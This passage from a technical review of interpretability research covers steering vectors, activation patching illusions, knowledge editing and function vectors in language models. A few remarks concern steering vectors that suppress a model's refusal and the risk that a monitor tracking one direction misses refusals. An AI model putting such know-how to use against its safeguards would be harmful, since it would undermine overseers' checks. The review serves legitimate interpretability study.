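Such a large number is hard to explain with the linear account, however. Suppose the model writes code whenever a vector extends at least a distance c along some direction g. The squared cosines between g and a set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so at least one of the 800 vectors has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or 0.035. At a length of 20, that vector extends at most 0.7 along g. Since it also makes the model write code, c is at most 0.7. But random vectors of length 20 in 2,048 dimensions typically extend about 0.44 along g in either direction, and about one in 18 would extend more than 0.7 in the direction of g. If the linear account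 were correct, at least one in 18 random vectors of this length should therefore make the model write code, which would be surprising and is easy to check.

Averaging the vectors gave clearer evidence against linearity. If 20 vectors each extend at least c along g, so does their average. Yet adding the average of the first 20 code vectors did not stop the model's normal refusal, and averages of many vectors produced code only when scaled up again.

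A better explanation is that the layers between 8 and 16 map many different inputs to nearly the same activations. The search selected for this convergence on the bomb question, but it also occurred on a question about feeding a cat. The code vectors, unlike random vectors, led to similar activations at layer 16.

Other behaviors may allow fewer alternative vectors. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers to mathematics problems. At each of layers 14 and 15, they trained a second vector orthogonal to the original, and neither new vector matched the original's accuracy. It may simply be easier to make a model write code than to improve its mathematics.

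Training can also produce different vectors when nothing requires them to differ. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors that make a model treat a code name as a particular function, such as division by four. Training runs that differed only in their random seed produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector from layer 3 of Gemma-3 12B still worked on a second set of test questions, although it was not aligned with the vector made from that set. This is weaker evidence because the two vectors came from different layers, where the same direction can have different effects.

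### Pushing toward output tokens

If much of a steering vector is arbitrary, some other part of it must cause the change in behavior. In many cases that part seems to point toward particular output tokens.

The logit lens applies the matrix that produces the logits to an activation from any layer, to see which token would rank highest. The matrix normally acts only on the last layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to predict which concepts a difference in means can steer. Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and recorded how often the logit lens gave the correct answer at each layer. A concept's highest accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across about two dozen concepts in five models.

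This reasoning is a cruder form of the first-order account. If W is the final matrix, then W(h + v) = Wh + Wv, so v should promote the tokens that score highest in Wv. This treats J as W, which ignores the layers between where v is added and W, as well as the rescaling before W.

Billa used a vector to steer Gemma 2 2B from answering "London" toward answering "Paris". Adding the vector at layer 13, where the logit lens never gave the correct answer, changed nothing, but adding it at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". In other tests on the same model, trained classifiers recognized the target answer from the activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. A difference-in-means vector can therefore fail to steer the model at a layer where the concept is easy to detect.

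The correlations are somewhat inflated by concepts that the logit lens never detects and that hardly respond to steering. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the five models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three. Billa also measured success by the probability of a single next token, which favors vectors that point to that token. In a demonstration on refusal, Billa measured how well a direction separated harmful from harmless prompts instead of using the logit lens, so the result is not evidence that refusal vectors work by promoting tokens directly.

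Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions called features, provide independent support. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) used the logit lens to identify the tokens that features promote. Features whose promoted tokens matched their effect on the generated text steered much better than features whose tokens matched only the inputs that activate them.

A steering vector can improve mathematical reasoning largely by promoting one token. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed over half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Its main effect was to make answers more likely to begin with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt, without any steering, recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding vector promoted "Step" and closed much less of the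 gap. After the last layer, the model only computes logits, so the success of these vectors cannot mean that the model does its reasoning in that layer. The vectors changed how the answer began, and the unmodified network produced the rest of it.

### Does the vector follow the letter or the meaning?

On a multiple-choice test, a steering vector can seem to change a model's judgment when it is really promoting an answer token. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, had four models classify behavior in social situations as taboo, normal or expected. They computed the vectors as differences in mean activations, using prompts in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so a vector from "taboo" to "expected" could also be a vector from "A" to "C". To distinguish the two, they kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters.

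| What A, B and C stand for | Push toward the old letter | Push toward the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The numbers are average changes in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the alternative, minus the effect of random vectors. The push toward the old letter persisted under every reassignment. The push toward the meaning was clearly positive only when "taboo" or "expected" kept its letter, so a vector that promoted only letters, regardless of meaning, could have produced it.

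Gao and colleagues computed the vectors from activations just before the answer, after the model had read the list of options. When they instead used activations from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the vectors' push toward the letters fell by 98%.

They also tested the null-space idea more directly than Venkatesh and Kurapath did. On many prompts, they computed how the difference between two letters' logits depends on each coordinate of the activation, which is one row of J minus another. At most 16 directions captured most of this sensitivity. The part of the steering vector along these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. The rest of the vector, with 84.6% of the squared length, had 1.0% of the effect. First-order predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects (0.83–0.96 on average), so the linear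 account works well here.

These figures imply that very different vectors would have nearly the same effect. Reversing the inert 84.6% would give a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.154 − 0.846 = −0.69. The new vector would point mostly the opposite way, but it should still push toward the old letters about 95% as strongly as the original.

In a larger test that also varied the names and order of the options, the steered Qwen2.5-7B followed the options' meaning more than their letters. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments, it did so on average under all five reassignments. The depth of steering may explain part of that result. Gao and colleagues steered in the middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 but about three quarters of the way through the network for the main test. When they varied the depth in the main test, the model followed meaning slightly more than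 letters at the halfway point, and followed letters more only when steered in later layers.

Free text has no answer letters to follow, and a vector's effect there can differ from its effect on multiple-choice questions. Using previously published vectors on two Llama 2 models, Gao and colleagues found that the refusal vector greatly increased refusal on multiple-choice questions but not in open-ended answers. The vector for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, did the reverse.

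### One mechanism, many vectors

Steering a behavior with a vector therefore doesn't prove that the vector is the model's only representation of that behavior. The mechanism may still be compact, though. In the two-dimensional example, infinitely many vectors trigger the behavior equally well, even though the network responds only to activity along (2, 1). So we can't infer how many dimensions, writers, readers or weights are involved from the number of vectors that work.

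Many vectors could also work because the network has many separate routes to the behavior. Following the vectors' effects through later layers can help show whether they use separate routes or a shared one. The code vectors had converged by layer 16, and different refusal vectors act through overlapping circuits, even though a model can have several refusal directions. Convergence near the output is less informative, because any vectors that lead to the same words have to converge there. When Sinii and colleagues steered at different layers, excluding the last, the average changes at the end of the network had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. But the vectors all made the model better at the same mathematics problems, so this similarity may only reflect similar outputs.

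A vector that steers well may also be useless for monitoring or erasing a behavior. Suppose a natural refusal in the two-dimensional example has the activation (2, 2). Steering with (3, −3) works as well as steering with (1, 1), but (2, 2) has no component along (3, −3). A monitor that tracked that direction would miss the refusal, and erasing the direction would leave the refusal intact. In real models, too, the best direction for steering is often not the best one for detection. Sadeghi and Becker found this for truthfulness and sentiment in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

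## When changing one direction has more effect than replacing the whole state

In the two-dimensional example, the vector (3, −3) caused refusals even though the natural refusal had no extent along it. Patching inserts only values from real runs, but a patch along a single direction can combine two real activations into one that no input produces. If h is the activation in the current run, h′ the activation in the other run and r a direction, the patched activation is

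h + (r·h′ − r·h)r

Patching a single direction r replaces the component of the activation h along r with the corresponding component of h′, the activation from the other run, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. This can change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use, and can even have a larger effect than replacing all of h with h′.

### A silent neuron that a patch switches on

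Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the first problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the output always equals the input. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but feeds nothing. The neuron h₂ feeds the output but stays at 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and copy parts of the hidden state from a run on the input 5.

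| Part copied | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output, but patching along their sum, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes it as much as copying h₃ does. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden state. This sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has on any input, and raises the output by 4.

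A patch along r works only if the two runs differ along r and later computations respond to r. A direction that the network uses has both properties. Here, the runs differ along r because of h₁, and later computations respond to r because of h₂, so the patch works without changing h₃.

### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

Earlier research had explained much of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 comes between these two groups but seemed to contribute little.

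Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP's neurons for a direction that carries the position signal, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent. DAS patches along a candidate direction from one prompt into another, measures how far the output moves toward the first prompt's correct answer, and adjusts the direction to increase that movement. The paired prompts differed only in the order of the two names, and a successful patch would make "John" the more likely name.

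On test prompts with new names and sentence templates, patching along the learned direction reduced the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's logit by 46.7% on average. Patching the whole MLP increased this difference by 8%, making the model slightly more confident in the right name.

The MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it, like changes to h₁, don't affect the MLP's output. Removing the null-space part from the learned direction cut its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, although patching along the null-space part alone had no effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned.

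There was better evidence for a direction that DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8. Changing the activation along this direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads cannot read. The heads known to produce the position signal also write along this direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier signals at that token position cannot bypass it. They also recommend checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

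### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such effects illusions. They regard them as facts about how a network represents information, and they argue that the null-space test also rejects good explanations. For example, the direction of h₃ in the toy network is (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

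That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction that the remainder spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1, and the output then rises to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. Their broader objection still holds, because the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 with rescaling and gives 2.6 without, so it does at least as well as h₃ on either version of the test. This happens because the toy network has a single output, so every remainder points along (0, 2, 1). GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, which gives the test more scope to distinguish directions.

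Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 small gets over 90% of these sentences right. They would treat 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that several components normally share a signal like position, so a component that shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both sides agree that this MLP does not normally carry the position signal, but they disagree about whether an effect of this size would have misled anyone.

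A more philosophical disagreement is over whether h₁ and h₂ in the toy network together carry two copies of the signal that always cancel. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, while patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, which is consistent with this reading. Wu and colleagues note that x − x + x computes x in two ways, and that no choice of axes is privileged. Makelov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this reading out, but find it implausible in real models. They argue that nearly every MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it would then contain such a pair, whatever the MLP's weights.

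Atticus Geiger, who had worked on DAS and co-written the reply, later co-authored the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version still uses the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Wu and colleagues had made that criticism of an experiment on factual knowledge that trained a separate direction for each pair of facts.

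### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the dispute into a question of measurement: how does the effect of one direction compare with the effect of the whole state? Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score (the Jacobian J, which has only one row when there is one score). To first order, patching along a unit vector r changes the score by

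(w·r)(r·Δ)

and whole-state patching changes it by w·Δ. If we split the activation along a full set of orthogonal directions, the effects of the separate patches add up to w·Δ. A part therefore has more effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts have a negative total.

For example, suppose the input changes the state's two coordinates by Δ = (3, 2) and the score weights them by w = (1, −1). Patching the first coordinate changes the score by 1 × 3 = +3, patching the second changes it by −1 × 2 = −2, and patching the whole state changes it by +1. Patching only the first coordinate has three times the effect of patching the whole state because it leaves out the input's change to the second coordinate, which lowers the score.

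The negative part need not be a separate mechanism that opposes the behavior. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the two runs agree on the second coordinate and whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.21. It changes the activation by (0.85, 0.35), so it moves the second coordinate even though the two runs agree on it. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21 only because patching along it moves the second coordinate back.

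For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

which exceeds the effect of the whole state unless w and Δ point the same way. In the toy network, where w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), it is about 8.3. The best direction would therefore push the output from 1 to 9.3, although the input it imitates gives only 5.

### How the training objective sets the size of the effect

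DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the desired answer rises. The loss therefore keeps falling as the patch's effect grows, even beyond the effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences at the last activation before the logits. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as changing the input, so the correct effect is known.

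Across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than changing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of changing the input. A second set of runs started from the same directions and changed only the objective, replacing cross-entropy with a squared error that is smallest when the patch matches the effect of changing the input. The resulting effects differed from that of changing the input by a median of 3%.

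Overfitting cannot explain most of this excess. On held-out test prompts from a set of factual questions, DAS still had a larger effect than changing the input in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could have a larger effect. The formula explains the excess better. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between w and the average Δ was about 80 degrees, at which the maximum effect under the formula is about 3.3 times that of replacing the whole state. Predictions from this angle were typically within 6% of the largest effect found by search.

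Earlier in the network, the last position also draws on other tokens, so whole-state patching at one token usually has only part of the effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect, even when they also patched another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input.

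Much of the excess effect came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make the last position attend to a token that would otherwise receive little attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect, while DAS kept only 25% of its effect at those 4,300 sites.

Minimizing the squared error against the full effect of changing the input still produced too large an effect at most sites, because a single site normally carries only part of the full effect. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the result was close to that target.

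### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or as an addition to a patch at one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as extra evidence about the site.
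3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, given the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each effect is expressed as a multiple of the effect of changing the input.

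| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none |
| Last activation before the logits | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching suggests that "sweet" at layer 8 matters more than "cherished" at layer 10, while the DAS results alone suggest the reverse. With attention held fixed, the DAS effect at "cherished" falls from 0.86 to 0.09, roughly the effect of patching the whole state.

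The check measures the size of an effect, which doesn't establish whether the direction is the right one. In the toy network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated fails because it has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), although independent evidence supports it. And if two real mechanisms in the same activation cancel, whole-state patching shows only their net effect.

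### Steering vectors trained for a large effect

A trained steering vector is even less constrained than a direction trained for patching. In patching, the size of the change depends on r·Δ, so the two runs must differ along r for the patch to have an effect. Steering adds αv whether or not any input changes the activation along v. Its first-order effect is αw·v, which for a given length of v is largest when v points along w, and w depends only on how later layers respond.

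In the toy network, the steering vector with the largest effect for its length is proportional to (0, 2, 1), with 80% of its squared length on h₂, the silent neuron. The difference in means between large and small inputs is proportional to (1, 0, 1). It has less effect for its length, but it leaves h₂ at 0 and works entirely through h₃, the network's normal route. Tanyel and Ayvaz find something similar for patching. In theory, patching in a difference in means should have about the same effect as patching in the whole state if all the inputs change the activation along one direction, and at most sites inside their models it came close.

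They did not test steering, so their numbers do not show how much trained steering vectors rely on unusual routes. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) suggests that the problem is serious. Wang and Veitch started from an existing method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful, which selects the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. When they computed the steering vectors from differences in means, steering the selected heads worked far better than steering 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that truthfulness was localized in the selected heads.

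Wang and Veitch then trained the interventions to favor truthful answers. Training on the selected heads now worked about as well as training on all the heads, but so did training on many of the random sets. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked equally well, and none of the five distinguished true from false answers especially accurately. If five separate heads can each produce the whole effect, intervening successfully on one of them does not show that truthfulness is located there.

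The "single-head" interventions added a vector only to the chosen head's output, but the vector's strength could depend on the outputs of every head in that layer. The experiments also cover only one model and one set of questions. Still, they show that comparing the chosen heads with random ones, a sensible control for averaged vectors, can lead to the opposite conclusion when the vectors are trained.

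A trained vector that makes a model refuse could work at a layer where copying in the entire activation from a natural refusal has no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the same worry about edits meant to remove a harmful behavior, because training might suppress the behavior while leaving intact the mechanism that normally produces it.

### Locating facts and editing them

This problem came up earlier in research on factual knowledge. Causal tracing, a form of denoising, adds random noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". It then restores the original activation at one layer and position, or often at several neighboring layers at once, and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used the average results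 of causal tracing to choose which MLP to edit with ROME, a method for changing individual facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers where tracing located a fact were the best ones to edit. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

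ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was also a poor predictor for other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and for related goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. It never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer on a noised input, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

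Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on dormant routes. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. When the neurons' activation is x, the edit adds (b·x)a to the MLP's output. For the edit to work, b·x must be large when the text mentions the subject, and adding a multiple of a must make later layers produce the new answer. Neither condition requires the MLP to have stored the old fact. Like the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the edit can pair a difference that the MLP does not normally pass on with an output that it does not normally produce.

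They tested this on GPT2-XL by approximating each ROME edit with a change to the activation along one direction. The approximation was close for layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction in the null space of W, the approximation's success rate fell almost to zero. An edit can use a dormant route and still achieve its purpose, which is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

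Later work has mostly supported Hase and colleagues, with some exceptions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found the same weak relationship in other models. Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it located the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one model, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where tracing showed little effect. These correlations compare whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact, so even the LLaDA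 result does not contradict theirs.

Other evidence for tracing comes from comparisons with weaker baselines. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing did slightly better on most measures than always editing the last three layers. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that methods for editing or removing knowledge are often reported to work much better on located components than on random ones. Tracing could beat both baselines by identifying a broad range of suitable layers, without identifying the best layer for any particular fact. Some developers still use tracing to find such a range. *Moir* (2026), for example, chooses a block of neighboring layers in each model from tracing results averaged over 100 prompts.

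## Testing whether steering sets a state the model computes from

Suppose an intervention makes a model report a running total of 10 instead of 9. It may have changed the number the model is tracking, or it may only have made the word "10" more likely. The next step of the calculation can distinguish the two. If the next instruction is to add 5, a changed total would lead to 15, but a bias toward the word "10" would not.

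In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve build a test on this idea. They count an edit as setting a state only if later computation uses the edited value according to its meaning. Researchers can't apply this test to most steering experiments, because nobody knows exactly how a model should continue from an activation steered toward, say, politeness. Shih, Winnicki and Darve therefore trained a model on a task with a known rule for every step.

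### A task with a known next step

The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, and writes down the state after each move. A state consists of three bits. Move a flips the first bit and move b flips the second, so anyone can work out these two "visible" bits by counting moves. The third bit also depends on the order of the moves. (The model prints this bit too. It is "hidden" only in the sense that counting moves does not reveal it.)

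With a suitable labeling of the states, a flips the hidden bit if the first bit was 1. In the version of the task based on the group D₈, b also flips the hidden bit if the first bit is 1. In the version based on the group Q₈, b flips it if the two visible bits differ. Starting from 00 with a hidden bit of 0, a then b leads to (11, 1) in both versions, while b then a leads to (11, 0).

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write these traces. They then edited the activation at layer 12, at the token where the model had just printed the hidden bit:

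h → h + P(μ(edited state) − μ(printed state))

Here μ is the average activation for a state, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. They had estimated this subspace from the differences between the average activations of states with opposite hidden bits. The printed text stays the same, so the trace might still show (11, 1) while the activation now indicates (11, 0). The table gives the correct next state in each case, where a⁻¹ is the move that undoes a.

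| Next move | From the printed state (11, 1) | From the edited state (11, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a | (01, 0) | (01, 1) |
| a⁻¹ | (01, 1) | (01, 0) |

An edit that simply made a hidden bit of 1 more likely would match the last column after a, but not after a⁻¹.

The model's next hidden bit agreed with the edited state on 80% of items in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. Agreement was about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces or in directions orthogonal to the chosen subspace. The baseline is near zero rather than 50% because the printed and edited states always lead to opposite hidden bits, and a model unaffected by the edit continues from the printed state. Replacing the whole activation with the average for the edited state worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit.

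Two controls test whether the edit gave the model a state to compute from or only an answer. In the first, the researchers kept the edited state and swapped the next move for one that should produce the other hidden bit. The model's prediction changed accordingly, matching the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈.

The second control used the activation from a single real trace that had passed through the edited state and then continued to the opposite hidden bit. If that activation already contained the next answer from its own trace, the model should have repeated that answer. Instead, the model applied the current move on 80% of items in Q₈ and 90% in D₈.

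The same edit left two comparison models at chance: the original Qwen model and one fine-tuned only on final answers. A linear classifier could read the printed hidden bit perfectly from the edited token in all three models, so a readable bit was not necessarily one that later layers would use in this way. The edit's failure in the comparison models is unsurprising for Q₈, since they hardly represented the next hidden bit at any layer. In D₈, however, classifiers could predict the next hidden bit from these models' activations with about 75% accuracy, and the edit still did not control it.

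The main results held up in Mistral-7B, where agreement was 93% and 94%. When Qwen generated the trace itself, agreement was only 66% in Q₈, below the 70% that Shih and colleagues had set in advance as the criterion for success, but it was 90% in D₈. The final answer followed the edited state on 72% and 85% of items. The edit need not persist inside the model to have this effect, because after the model prints one wrong hidden bit, later steps can read the mistake from the text.

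The edit is also similar to making the model misread a letter it has just written, after training that rewarded it for writing such letters down. So the experiment shows that an edit can set a state under favorable conditions, but it doesn't show whether ordinary steering vectors do so.

### One stored bit, one reader or several

Shih and colleagues then traced how the edited bit reaches the next prediction by cutting 38 candidate paths one at a time. Most were attention connections, which carry information from one token position to another in a particular layer. They measured the edit's effect as the share of items where the prediction followed the edited state minus the share where it followed the printed one.

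In Q₈, cutting one connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, reducing it from 0.595 to 0.035. This connection runs from the hidden-bit token to the position where the model predicts the next hidden bit. No other cut removed more than 15%. Cutting a matched connection from the visible bits made almost no difference, and restoring the original connection's contribution brought the effect back.

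In D₈, the same connection was the most important but accounted for only 24% of the effect. A route of four connections accounted for 68.7% on average over ten sets of test items. Three of them read the hidden bit, in layers 22, 23 and 25, and the fourth reads the next move, in layer 19.

In both versions, the stored value is localized in the "few dimensions" sense. The activation has 3,584 dimensions, but editing one direction gave the full effect in Q₈, and editing two was enough in D₈. However, only Q₈ has a single connection that does nearly all the reading. Finding these directions would not have shown a researcher how many parts of the network use the value.

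The D₈ connections also seem to overlap. In one set of items, cutting the first three together removed 33% of the effect, and cutting the layer 23 connection as well raised this to 68%. On its own, the layer 23 connection accounted for only about 9% on average. This would make sense if layers 22 and 23 were partly redundant, like the inputs to an OR gate. The four-connection route is also not the only important one, since cutting it did more damage than cutting nearly all, but not all, of 1,000 random sets of four connections.

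The 94% figure is about the edit's effect, and the model's ordinary computation may work differently. Shih and colleagues required that a cut leave unedited behavior intact, and they report that with the layer 22 connection cut, the model still gives the correct next hidden bit on about 80% of unedited items. The connection therefore seems necessary for the edit to work but not for the task. Presumably the model has another way to get the hidden bit, perhaps from the moves.

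### Function vectors

To find out whether a standard steering method also sets a state, Shih and colleagues used function vectors. These come from research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt. Given "dog → perro, cat → gato, house →", a model will usually answer "casa" without any instruction to translate. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector that carries the task:

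1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "dog → gato, cat → perro". Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

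Todd and colleagues built vectors from 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads. On prompts with a query but no examples, adding these vectors about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

A function vector does more than promote a fixed answer, because its effect depends on the input, as with the edit to the hidden bit. The antonym vector must produce "cold" after "hot" and "hot" after "cold", which no fixed shift from one word to another can do. The vectors also had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that they need later computation to produce an answer.

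*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 72 combinations of task and model, using vectors computed as differences in means between prompts with and without examples. In 10 combinations, steering worked even though the logit lens did not reveal the right answer at any layer of the unsteered model. A more powerful classifier could recover the answer in five of these. This limits Billa's finding that the logit lens predicts where steering will succeed, at least for vectors that convey a task rather than an answer.

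Shih and colleagues first made a function vector for flipping the hidden bit in Q₈. It produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out items, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the function vector was 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and the cosine between them was only 0.254. At most 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that similar behavior need not come from the same local edit.

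This is true, but the function vector may still work through the same stored bit. Multiplying the cosine by the relative length gives 0.254 × 2.19 ≈ 0.56, so the function vector contains roughly half of the direct edit, along with much else. Removing the part inside the subspace would show whether the rest still changes the answer. In Gao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, a similarly small share of a steering vector had nearly all of its effect.

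### Comparing steering with the model's own activation

If steering works by recreating the state that a model normally reaches on a task, copying in that state should work too. The steering vector should also work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between a run that performs the task and one that doesn't. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions with function vectors for turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and for translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B.

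They ran each model on 64 prompts with shuffled examples and intervened at the last token, after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. They measured how much each intervention favored the right answer over a particular wrong one, then divided this by the effect of copying in activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. This reference intervention produced the right answer on every prompt.

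| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector at full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Natural change for that prompt, enlarged | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.61 | 0.09 |
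| The other task's function vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The random direction and the four rows before it are all set to the full size of the function vector, which is 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Both predictions failed, since copying the real activation at one layer had almost no effect, and a function vector of natural size also had almost none.

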